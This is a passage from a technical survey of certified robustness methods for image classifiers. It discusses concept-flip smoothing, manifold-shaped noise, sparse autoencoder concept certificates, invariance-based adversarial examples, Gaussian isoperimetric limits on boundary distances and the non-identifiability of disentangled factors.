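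Flipping some concepts more often than others would partly solve this problem. The proof by Lee and colleagues compares how likely each noisy list is before and after the attack, and it doesn't require the same flip probability for every concept. At ρ = 0.3, certifying against one changed concept requires a p of only 0.786. One could therefore flip an influential concept more often to make changes to it easier to certify, though the noise would also disturb the answer more. The certificate would then list the permitted combinations of changes instead of giving a single number.

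### Concepts that change together

Independent flips also produce descriptions of birds that can't exist. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), designers usually split a concept with several values into yes-or-no questions, such as "black wing" and "white wing". Turning a black wing white then takes two flips. With ρ = 0.1, both flips happen in 1% of noisy lists and exactly one happens in 18%. A single flip leaves the wing with both colours, or with neither unless a third colour also flips. The certificate therefore depends heavily on how the generator draws contradictory descriptions.

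The original method of Lee and colleagues avoids this because it allows a coordinate to have more than two values. Wing colour could be one coordinate with five values, so changing black to white would be one change. But the guarantee becomes harder to obtain. If the noise keeps the colour 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, certifying one change requires a p of about 0.986 instead of 0.944.

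Dependencies between separate concepts are harder to handle. Most bottleneck models treat concepts as independent given the image (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026), so correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Chen and Zhao make the same assumption in their robustness theorem (*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, 2025). Newer models drop this assumption, some by linking concepts through a causal graph and others by using correlated Gaussian variables (*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026).

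A certificate could use such a model to draw realistic combinations of concepts, but it would then depend on which concepts are flipped as well as how many. The simple formula works because, with independent noise and a single ρ, all pairs of flips are equivalent. With correlated noise, flipping two concepts that usually occur together differs from flipping two that rarely do, so each combination needs its own calculation.

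It also isn't obvious which dependencies the noise should respect. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept affects the concepts it causes, but not those that are only correlated with it. Black wings and black tails may go together in the data, but noise that copied this correlation would rarely test the model on a bird with black wings and a white tail, even though such a bird is possible.

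### Flips that should change the answer

A head that reads concepts should respond when they change. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) studies models that bypass their concepts by passing other information about the image to the head. These models respond less to both correct and incorrect concept changes. A large certified radius can therefore be a sign that the model is bypassing its concepts.

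*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) reports a training method that raises the smallest successful change to a list of concepts from 0.46 to over 4,200. Each list has 312 values between 0 and 1, so no two can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If any list really were 4,200 away from the nearest decision boundary, the head would make the same prediction for every possible list and could not distinguish the 15 bird species in the test.

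The number of concept flips an answer should survive depends on how many concepts separate the classes. Chen and Zhao's classifier tolerates (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down, if every two classes differ in at least d attributes. For example, a no-entry sign is red and round and has a slash. Suppose every other sign differs from it in all three attributes. If an attack makes the model predict blue instead of red, the predicted attributes are still closest to "no entry", so the answer should stay the same. If another sign differs only in being blue, the same change gives exactly that sign's attributes, so the tolerance is zero.

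This limits what anyone can certify for birds. Suppose a classifier reads only 15 yes-or-no concepts, and each of the 200 species has a typical list of answers with a certified radius of 3. Each typical list has 576 lists within that radius, counting itself, and two species can't share any of them, so the classifier would need 115,200 lists, but only 32,768 exist. This count doesn't rule out a radius of 2 for every species, but that would use almost three quarters of all lists. The limit doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' ordinary classifier because it reads the whole image.

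Their experiments, however, have no correct label for a changed image. They keep only generated images on which both classifiers agree, and use the shared prediction as the reference label before and after the change. This is reasonable for the original image, because both classifiers start from the same answer. But their agreement is only modest evidence that the answer is right, since both use the same pretrained network and may share its mistakes. This filter also removes images on which the classifiers disagree, many of which probably lie near a decision boundary, so both classifiers may look more stable than they would on all images.

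After a concept flips, it is much harder to justify assuming that the correct label stays the same. If 10 of a bird's 15 concepts change, the picture may well show another species, and a classifier that keeps the old label is then wrong. Even one flip can change the correct label if two species differ only in that concept.

The annotations in CUB could help separate the cases. For each changed list, one could look up which species fits it best and count a changed answer as an error only if the original species still fits best. Without this check, the 45% of answers that the bottleneck changed after one flip can't be read as an error rate. The actual error rate could even be higher than 45%, because some of the 55% that stayed the same should perhaps have changed.

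## Noise shaped by the data: manifold smoothing and sparse autoencoder concepts

Flipping concepts independently can produce descriptions of birds that don't exist, and adding equal noise to every pixel gives grainy images unlike ordinary photographs. Niazi and colleagues' Randomized Manifold Smoothing instead measures how images similar to x differ from one another and adds noise that varies in the same way. The certified region therefore reaches furthest in the directions where similar images differ most. The method needs no generator, prompts or named properties. It works on any list of numbers, including the concept values from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal numbers as a few active concepts.

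### Noise from 500 neighbours

The procedure for one input x is as follows.

1. Find the 500 training examples closest to x in Euclidean distance.
2. Compute their covariance matrix. It gives a set of perpendicular directions and the variance λ of the neighbours along each one.
3. Make noisy copies of x by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ²λ along each direction.
4. Classify the copies and compute a lower bound p on the probability of the most common answer.
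5. Divide all movement along each direction by √λ. The noise now has the same strength σ in every direction, so the usual theorem gives a radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p).
6. Undo the division. The ball of radius r becomes an ellipsoid that reaches r√λ along each direction.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, and its neighbours have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 along them. With σ = 0.5, the noise has standard deviations of 1 and 0.25. If the classifier changes its answer when the second coordinate rises by 0.5, the boundary is two standard deviations of noise away. Then p is 0.977 and r = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the certified ellipse reaches 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. Noise with equal standard deviations in both coordinates would certify a circle of radius 0.5, which reaches a quarter as far along the first coordinate.

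If the boundary instead lies 0.5 away along the first coordinate, it is half a standard deviation away, so p falls to 0.69 and r to 0.25. The ellipse then reaches 0.5 along the first coordinate and 0.125 along the second. The circle still has a radius of 0.5, so it now covers more than the ellipse. Shaped noise therefore helps when the classifier is relatively insensitive to the directions in which the neighbours vary.

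### Results on faces and captions

Niazi and colleagues tested two networks. One detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the other labels each pixel of a face as hair, lips or one of 17 other classes. The table gives certified accuracy on 100 test images for each task.

| σ | Smiles, uniform noise | Smiles, shaped noise | Pixel labels, uniform noise | Pixel labels, shaped noise |
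|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 92% | 26.9% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 45% | 86% | 27.0% | 67.8% |

The 45% comes from the classifier predicting "no smile" for every image under strong uniform noise, which is correct for 45 of the 100, so it isn't evidence that the classifier still recognises some smiles. Because the prediction never varies, the classifier also receives the largest radius the test can give.

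As with the concept certificates on RIVAL-10, the number of noisy copies sets that maximum. With 100 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the lower bound on p can't exceed 0.001^(1/100), or about 0.933, so the radius can't exceed 1.50σ. At σ = 1, the average radius for shaped noise was 1.16. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, the limit would be about 3.8σ.

The number of test images also limits precision. With 86 correct certificates out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 92%. Shaped noise gave similar results on up to 1,000 images, so chance can't explain the large gaps in the table.

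They also added noise to CLIP's image embeddings and tested how well the model matched each image to its caption among ordinary and deliberately altered ones. At σ = 0.1, the right caption came first for 41.5% of images with shaped noise and 3.1% with uniform noise, compared with 41.3% without noise. These figures measure accuracy under noise and don't certify robustness. If the embeddings have length 1, as CLIP's normally do, uniform noise with σ = 0.1 in 512 coordinates is about 2.3 times as long as the embedding, so the low accuracy with uniform noise is not surprising.

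### Equal σ, unequal noise

The same problem affects the comparison on faces. In manifold smoothing, σ multiplies the neighbours' standard deviations instead of setting the noise directly. At σ = 1, the uniform noise had a typical length of 388, which is 6.4 times the shaped noise's 60.5.

Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that noise with the same σ can differ in size, and they add two comparisons on the smile classifier in their appendix. The first spreads uniform noise over all pixels but shortens it to the length of the shaped noise. The second also confines it to the 500 directions in which the neighbours vary.

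| σ of the shaped noise | Uniform, same σ | Uniform, same length | Uniform in 500 directions, same length | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At σ = 0.5, most of the original gap disappears when the noise has the same length. At σ = 1, matching the length makes little difference, but confining the noise to the 500 directions raises certified accuracy from 47% to 82%. Scaling the noise by the neighbours' variances then adds four percentage points, which is four images. Most of the advantage clearly comes from leaving out the other directions, though the paper describes the scaling as a consistent further benefit.

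None of these comparisons shows that the 500 directions have to come from similar faces. Differences between aligned photographs tend to be smooth patches of light and dark, and a network may tolerate such patches better than fine-grained noise, regardless of what the patches depict. Smooth random patterns of the same length would be a useful control.

### Directions without any guarantee

A face image in these experiments has 150,528 pixel values, but the noise moves it in only 500 directions. Smoothing provides no protection in the other roughly 150,000 directions, so the ellipsoid has no width there, and an arbitrarily small change could alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

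Real photographs almost always differ from x in some of the missing directions. A neighbour could lie inside the ellipsoid only if x were an exact blend of the 500 neighbours, which a new photograph practically never is. In practice, the certified region therefore contains none of the images that determined its shape.

The region is also small within the 500 directions. In the rescaled coordinates of step 5, every neighbour is about 22.3 units from the neighbours' average, which follows from the algebra of covariance matrices. If x is near that average, a radius of 1.16 reaches about 5% of the way to each neighbour. Along any single direction it covers 1.16 standard deviations, which may be a visible change if the neighbours differ greatly in that direction. But typical noise at σ = 1 is about 22 units long in these coordinates, so the noisy faces that Niazi and colleagues show at this level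 have changed far more than the certificate covers.

Adding weak uniform noise in the remaining directions would give the ellipsoid some width. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the width would be at most 0.03 on each side. This might reduce accuracy only slightly, because accuracy was still 93% with uniform noise of that strength on all pixels. But the neighbours are typically at a pixel distance of about 60 from their average, so a width of 0.03 would rarely include another photograph.

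Niazi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their ellipsoid approaches an ideal one. They assume that real images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The ideal ellipsoid follows the flat space that touches this surface at x. The relative error has two parts. The first is proportional to √(m/k), where m is the surface's dimension and k is the number of neighbours. The second grows as the neighbourhood becomes large relative to the surface's curvature. With m = 20 and k = 500, √(m/k) is 0.2.

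The theorem assumes the method keeps exactly m directions, but the main experiments kept all 500. An ablation suggests that the number of directions kept matters little at small and moderate noise, and that keeping fewer can help slightly when the noise is strong. The smoothing certificate is valid for any fixed covariance matrix, and the theorem only concerns whether the region has the intended shape.

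### A changed image has its own neighbours

The certificate covers a classifier that uses the noise estimated at x even when it receives a changed image z. A deployed system would receive only z, so it would estimate new noise from z's neighbours and in effect run a different classifier, which the certificate at x does not cover.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that this is serious even when only the strength of the noise varies. In N dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ almost always has a length close to σ√N, with a spread of only about 0.7σ. For a 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet photograph, σ√N is about 443σ. Reducing σ by 1% therefore shortens typical noise by 4.4σ, so the noisy copies made at the two strengths hardly overlap, and a worst-case classifier can give one answer on the first set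 and another on the second. With p = 0.9, no certificate based on p alone is possible if the noise at the changed image is less than 99.7% as strong as at the original.

Their theorem is less strict in 500 dimensions, where the limit for p = 0.9 is about 93%. The length of the shaped noise had a standard deviation of 12% across the test faces, although it probably varies less between images that are close to each other.

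A change in the noise's directions is worse. If z has even one neighbour that x doesn't, the noisy copies of x and z generally lie in different 500-dimensional spaces and have practically no images in common. The worst-case classifier can then give a completely different answer for z, however high p is.

Niazi and colleagues cite this earlier work and reply that they hold the covariance fixed at its value for x as the input changes, just as standard smoothing holds its noise fixed. This makes their theorem correct. But standard smoothing uses the same noise for every input, so anyone can run the certified classifier on a changed input z. With manifold smoothing, they would need to know the original x to choose the right noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also stresses that the original and changed inputs must receive the same noise.

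For the deployed system, the argument holds only if x and z have the same 500 neighbours. They certainly do if the distance between x and z is less than half the gap between x's distances to its 500th and 501st neighbours. If the 500th neighbour is 60 away and the images lie on a 20-dimensional surface, that gap is typically around 0.006, so the guaranteed radius is only about 0.003.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* addresses this problem for noise that varies in strength. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and a second uses that σ to label the image. The label is certified within the smaller of their two radii, and their error probabilities add. Manifold smoothing could similarly choose from a short list of covariance matrices. But if the choice were certified using noise of equal strength in every direction, the final region would have to fit inside a ball, which might cut off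 the ellipsoid's long axes. Using one covariance matrix for the whole dataset would avoid the problem, but the noise would fit each image less closely.

### Is the variation among neighbours semantic?

Niazi and colleagues report that their noise changes smiles, open or closed mouths, eye shape, skin tone and hair. This suggests that the noise directions have some meaning, but the classifier's task is to recognise smiles. The method ignores labels when it selects neighbours, so one direction may lead from serious faces to smiling ones. If the ellipsoid reached far enough in that direction, the certificate would guarantee a wrong answer. The small radii make this less likely, but they also mean that the certificate probably doesn't cover the altered smiles in the illustrations.

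The choice of neighbours depends on pixel distance, which can differ greatly from similarity in content. Moving a face sideways by ten pixels can change an image more by this measure than replacing the face with another person's in the same pose. Súkeník and colleagues suspect this mismatch is one reason their own rule for choosing noise, also based on distances to neighbours, worked less well on images than on a toy dataset. Niazi and colleagues accept that their assumption suits standardised photographs such as CelebA's better than ordinary ones.

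They also trained classifiers only on faces without a given attribute, such as eyeglasses, and tested them on faces with it. Many certificates still held, with the largest losses for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and the absence of a beard. But the neighbours came from faces without the attribute, so nothing made the noise vary that attribute. The experiment shows that predictions on unfamiliar faces can be locally stable, but it doesn't certify that a prediction stays the same when someone puts on glasses.

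### Noise on sparse autoencoder concepts

Distances may be more meaningful if each coordinate represents a concept. Concept bottlenecks need people to label the concepts first, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds its own. Its encoder turns a model's internal numbers e into a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds e as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

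e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Researchers hope that each direction will then represent one concept, which people can name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Niazi and colleagues smoothed *CFM* (2026), a system that applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's features for small image patches. A linear head uses the resulting concepts to assign one of ImageNet's categories, with 78.6% accuracy before smoothing. Niazi and colleagues added noise directly to the 8,192 concept values.

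| σ | Certified accuracy, uniform noise | Certified accuracy, shaped noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.0% | 68.1% |
| 0.1 | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 47.2% |

The accuracies of 63.8% and 0% at σ = 0.5 again come from noise of very different lengths. In one example at σ = 1, uniform noise moved the concept values by 90.27 and shaped noise by 5.15. Uniform noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 4.5, close to that of the shaped noise at σ = 1, and its certified accuracy is higher (64.0% against 47.2%). The certified regions still differ in shape. That example suggests that the shaped certificates reach about 0.15 along a typical one of their 500 directions, while the uniform ones reach at most 0.075 but in all 8,192 directions.

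Smoothing isn't actually necessary here because, as with any linear head, we can calculate the radius exactly. For an ellipsoid shaped by the neighbours, the largest safe radius in rescaled coordinates is

r = lead at x / standard deviation of the lead among the neighbours,

using the rival that gives the smallest value. If the lead is 3 and its standard deviation among the 500 neighbours is 2, then r = 1.5. This certificate needs no noisy copies, has no sampling limit and applies to the original classifier. It also shows that the 0% isn't evidence of a fragile head, because the exact radius doesn't depend on σ. Strong noise simply prevents any category from reliably winning a majority.

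### Concepts that change too easily

A certificate on concept values helps with real inputs only if similar inputs produce similar concepts. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They searched for a one-token change (a token is a word or part of a word) that would alter the active concepts as much as possible. Only about 20–30% of the original top concepts remained. An attack could also nearly double the overlap with the concepts of an unrelated text.

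The language model itself seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a text's general topic or sentiment from the model's internal activations. After the attacks, the share of texts these classifiers got wrong rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The autoencoder therefore probably adds fragility of its own, although a classifier for one broad property can't show that all the finer meaning survived.

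Replacing one token can also change what a short text means, and then some concepts should change. In a milder test, another language model replaced one word with a synonym, and 66–73% of the top concepts remained. None of the five individual concepts that the researchers tracked for each text switched on or off. Strongly active concepts may therefore be fairly stable under ordinary rewording, even though the list as a whole is not.

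*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) traces similar losses to the cutoff in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest values and set the rest to zero. Suppose k = 2 and three concepts have values of 0.9, 0.51 and 0.50, so the third is set to zero. If a rewording swaps the last two values, the second concept is set to zero instead. The swap changes the list of values by 0.014 before the cutoff and by 0.72 after it. Because of such jumps, a TopK autoencoder has no finite Lipschitz constant, so such a constant cannot be used to convert a certificate on its concepts into one on its input. The losses are concentrated in rare concepts near the cutoff and shrink when the autoencoder is trained to rank concepts consistently across paraphrases.

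Stable concepts may still not match their names. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several ways of scoring the concepts of image autoencoders. In one, a language model guesses a concept's meaning from captions of image patches, and a language model then uses that guess to predict where the concept will be active in other images. They checked this score in a user study. Standard measures, such as how few concepts are active, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Having few active concepts is therefore poor evidence that the coordinates are semantic.

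In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built a more direct test from pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. They checked whether the matching concept changed in the expected direction while the others stayed the same. Autoencoders with more concepts sometimes did worse. The same pairs could test a concept-space certificate by measuring how often the second image's concepts fall inside the region certified around the first. With current manifold smoothing, they would almost always fall outside, because the certified region is an ellipsoid with no width in about 7,700 of the 8,192 directions.

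## Limits that apply to every attempt: changed labels, crowded boundaries and undetermined features

Three problems remain whichever space and region a certificate uses. The region may contain inputs whose correct label differs from the original input's. In a latent space with many dimensions, nearly every input may lie close to a class boundary. Unlabeled photographs are not enough to determine which direction is "smile" and which is "age". Researchers have proved theorems about all three problems, but each theorem depends on assumptions that some methods avoid.

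### Answers that stay the same when they should change

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer without changing the correct answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues study invariance-based adversarial examples, their term for inputs altered so that the correct answer changes but the model's answer doesn't.

To produce such inputs, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, uses some of them as scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. They also searched for similar pairs for an ordinary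 ResNet and found them. The distance between the two images' class scores is zero, so any certificate that uses this distance covers both.

The researchers blame the usual training loss, which doesn't push a network to use all the evidence about a class once it has enough to identify that class. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, while training the network to remove information about the class from those numbers.

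The changes in that experiment had no size limit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found the same failure inside certified regions. For each of 100 handwritten digits, they looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. No pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. For 37 of the 100 altered digits, at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new class. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand under the same limit, and people relabelled 88% of those.

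They gave these digits to a network proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly under any change of this size. The network gave 96% of the automatically altered digits their original label, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. People had kept the original label for the same shares of digits, so the network probably got almost every relabelled digit wrong. The proof is valid, but it counts the original label as correct for every change of this size.

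A limit of 0.4 is unusually large, and Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image collection had networks this robust. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19, far beyond the radii of 0.5 to 3 that Cohen and colleagues certified. Semantic certificates do cover changes this visible, such as the hue shift that turns a red traffic sign green.

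Keeping the radius small doesn't fully solve the problem either. Even networks trained to resist pixel changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an ordinary network did. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data improved agreement, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

Tests of ordinary robustness can miss this failure. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier has to tell the spheres apart, but it measures a point's length from only 490 of the coordinates. No movement along the inner sphere changes its answer, so every inner point looks perfectly robust. But if an inner point's ignored coordinates are all zero, raising one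 of them to 0.83 moves the point to the outer sphere, since 1² + 0.83² ≈ 1.3², and the classifier still places it on the inner one.

### Why no distance solves this in general

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the correct labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. If a distance is not aligned, some input is closer to a member of another class than to a member of its own. Any radius around that input large enough to include the member of its own class also includes the member of the other class, whose correct label is different, while a smaller radius excludes a harmless change, one that keeps the correct label the same.

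Finding an aligned distance is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes. The argument holds for any distance between inputs, including the number of changed concepts and the distance between sentence embeddings.

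A single certificate is safe even if the distance is not aligned, as long as its radius stops before the nearest member of another class. The lemma therefore rules out covering every harmless change with an unaligned distance, but it still allows certificates that cover some of them.

### Projected Displacement

A region can cover more harmless changes if it extends further in some directions than in others. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure called Projected Displacement, which depends on where a change is heading. They call a direction u at an input x unsafe if moving far enough along it reaches an input with a different correct label. Let g(u) be the distance at which x's class ends in that direction. The threat of a change δ is then

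the largest value of ⟨δ, u⟩ / g(u) over all unsafe directions u,

or zero if none of these values is positive.

If the class ends after 5 units in an unsafe direction, a change of 4 units along it has a threat of 4/5 = 0.8 from that direction. A change of 8 units at an angle of 60 degrees to it has the same threat, because it also moves 4 units in the unsafe direction. A change of 20 units at a right angle to the unsafe direction has zero threat from it.

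Any change that alters the correct label has a threat above 1, because it points in an unsafe direction and is longer than the distance at which the class ends in that direction. Every valid input within a threat of 1 therefore has the same correct label as x by construction.

g(u) depends on the correct label of every input, which the classifier is supposed to learn, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate g(u) from labelled training images. For ImageNet, they choose 50 representative images per class, treat the direction from x to each representative of another class as unsafe, and assume that x's class ends halfway to that representative. This gives 49,950 unsafe directions for each x. The rule also requires the correct label of x, because that determines which representatives belong to other classes.

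With the halfway assumption, the region within a threat of 1 consists of all images closer to x than to any of those representatives. This is a nearest-neighbour rule in pixel distance, so it has the weaknesses of pixel distance. In their tests, 20 representatives per class were enough to exclude every training image of another class, but unseen images could still fall inside. They also report that images with heavy noise, blur or compression have a small threat, while changes that alter the class have a large one. The measure therefore describes harmless changes better than a ball does, but it does not prove that a given change is harmless.

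### Crowded boundaries in a Gaussian latent space

Classes may lie close together even when they are known perfectly. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that images come from a generator whose latent values are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Any classifier of these images then divides the latent space into regions, one for each class.

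Their main tool is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region has probability Φ(a), the points inside it or within distance η of it have total probability at least Φ(a + η). Among regions of equal probability, a region on one side of a flat boundary grows the least, and its total is exactly Φ(a + η).

Suppose one class has half the probability, so that a = 0. Since Φ(2) is 0.977, about 98% of all points lie in this class or within distance 2 of it. A typical point in 512 dimensions has a length of √512, or about 22.6, so moving by less than 9% of that length can take almost any image into the class.

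The boundaries are even closer when there are more classes. The table follows from the theorem for classes that are equally common.

| Number of classes | Median distance to another class, at most | Points within 1 of another class, at least | Points within 2 of another class, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 89% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 98% | 99.9% |

These limits also apply to certified radii. With two equally common classes, no method can certify a latent radius above 0.67 for more than half of the points, whether it uses smoothing, Lipschitz constants or an exact calculation.

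Real networks are much less robust than the limits allow. Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent values on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. By the theorem, a quarter of the images in each case can change class with a movement of at most 1.6% of the typical latent length. For the networks they tested, a movement of 0.25–0.36% was enough on CIFAR-10 and 0.61–0.66% on house numbers. Better training could therefore increase these distances about two- to sixfold before reaching the limit.

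Fawzi and colleagues also show how to extend a guarantee from generated images to all images. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for a generated image x and every generated image within pixel distance r of it. Each new input is replaced with the nearest generated image before being classified. If the input is within r/2 of x, its replacement is no farther from the input than x is, so the replacement is within r of x and gets the same answer. This would extend generator-based certificates to changes in individual pixels. But it requires finding the nearest generated image exactly, and r is a pixel distance rather than a change in latent values.

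### Fragile classifiers or a poor distance?

The theorem holds for any way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do it. If people would describe half of the generated faces as smiling, at least 95% of faces lie within a distance of 2 from one they would place in the other group. A perfect classifier would have the same boundaries, and so the same short distances. Fawzi and colleagues measure how far an image must move before the classifier's answer changes, whether or not the correct answer changes too, so their theorem alone can't show that a classifier makes mistakes.

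A simple example suggests that measuring change by latent distance is most of the problem. Suppose the first of 512 latent values determines whether a face is smiling, with positive values for smiles. Moving it from 1 to −1 changes a clear smile to a clearly unsmiling expression. That movement is only 9% of a latent vector's typical length because the other 511 values, which determine everything else in the photograph, don't change. With only five latent values, such as five facial attributes, the typical length would be about 2.2, and the same movement would look large.

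The bound also concerns movement in every direction at once, so it doesn't limit a certificate for one chosen property. In this example, the second latent value could change by any amount without changing the classification of the smile.

Fragility is a better explanation when the short movement barely changes the image. If the generator has a Lipschitz constant L, a latent movement of 2 changes the image by at most 2L. If L is small, people would have to assign different classes to nearly identical images. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, then smooth generators with very many latent dimensions can't describe natural images. They add that their results limit the size of a change in pixels, and that how visible the change is to people is much harder to measure.

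Using a separate generator for each class avoids part of this ambiguity. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) applies the isoperimetric inequality in this setting. The classes can then be far apart, and a perfect classifier has no nearby boundary. But if a classifier misclassifies 1% of the images in a class, at least half of the class lies within a distance of 2.33 from an error, and 99% lies within 4.65. These are real errors, because every image from that generator belongs to the same class. The inequality therefore seems most damaging for classifiers that already make some mistakes, as all classifiers do in practice.

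### Why photographs alone don't determine the "smile" axis

The example above assumed that one latent value controls the smile. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, no algorithm can find such values from unlabelled data.

Suppose smile s and age a are independent standard Gaussian values, and a generator turns them into a photograph. Define two other values:

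u = (s + a)/√2 and v = (a − s)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A Gaussian cloud of points looks the same after a rotation, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussian values. A second generator could take u and v, recover s and a from them, and produce the same photograph as the first, so both generators produce the same photographs equally often. No number of photographs can show whether the true factors are s and a or u and v.

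The theorem covers any independent factors that have a probability density. The proof converts each factor to a Gaussian value, rotates the values together and converts them back. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, and each makes every new coordinate depend on every original factor.

This can make a certificate along a "smile" axis badly misleading. Suppose a classifier's lead for the current answer is 1 − 2s + 2a, and the face starts at s = a = 0. Along u, smile and age increase together, so their effects cancel and the lead stays at 1. If an algorithm finds u, someone may well name it "smile", because faces smile more as u increases. The certificate along this axis would then have no upper limit, although increasing smile alone removes the lead at s = 0.5.

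This problem affects a certified ball less. The lead falls by at most √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, per unit of movement, so the radius is about 0.35. The radius is the same in both coordinate systems because a rotation preserves distances. But other transformations also leave the data unchanged, such as rotating each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. These can stretch distances, so the data don't determine the ball either.

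Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

The task may still be possible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem ignores structure in real data, which may lead some models to the right factors. The theorem also doesn't apply where people supply the meaning, as they do for colour formulas and concept bottlenecks. It is a greater concern for GCert, which derives its directions from the generator alone.

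### Recovering blocks of features from pairs

Labelling every property takes a lot of work, but pairs of related images can be enough to separate one group of properties from another. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) divides the true factors into an invariant block, which is the same for both images in a pair, and a variant block, which may differ. For example, two views of a robot pushing a cube might share the cube's position but differ in camera angle.

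Their method needs no generator. It first trains an encoder to give related observations similar features, while keeping the features uncorrelated and with variance 1. The theory assumes that the true factors are Gaussian and that each later state is a weighted sum of the earlier state and fresh Gaussian noise. Under these assumptions, an earlier theorem shows that the best features are a rotation of the true factors. A rotation preserves distances, but it may still mix the two blocks.

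The pairs then remove the mixing. Suppose smile is the only invariant factor and lighting the only variant one. After training, the first feature might be

r = cos θ · smile + sin θ · lighting.

If two photographs show the same smile but their lighting differs by 1, their values of r differ by sin θ. If the method requires these values to be equal, sin θ must be zero, and r is the smile value up to sign. The same argument works for larger blocks if the changes in the pairs together cover every direction of the variant block. If lighting and camera angle always changed in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two would never vary, and the method could treat it as invariant content.

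The theorem recovers blocks of properties, not individual properties. If smile and age are both in the invariant block, the learned features may still mix them. But distances within the block are correct, so a certified ball of radius 0.3 in the learned features is also a ball of radius 0.3 in the true factors. Earlier results, including one by von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), recover the shared block only up to an invertible transformation, which could stretch distances by any amount.

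A second theorem, on robustness, shows that changes in the variant block have no effect on the output of a predictor that uses only the invariant features. This holds for changes of any size within the range the model covers, whereas an ordinary certificate holds only up to a fixed radius.

In practice, paired features never agree perfectly. Hua and colleagues show that if the mean squared disagreement is ε, and the mean squared difference in variant factors within pairs is at least μ in every direction, the leak between the blocks is at most √(ε/μ). With ε = 0.01 and μ = 1, a variant change of length 1 moves the invariant features by at most 0.1. If a head's answer stays the same when those features move by up to 0.2, it will also stay the same for variant changes up to length 2. If the pairs contained less variation, with μ = 0.04, the leak could be as large as 0.5, and the answer would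 be guaranteed only for variant changes up to length 0.4. This calculation still assumes that the encoder has learned an exact rotation.

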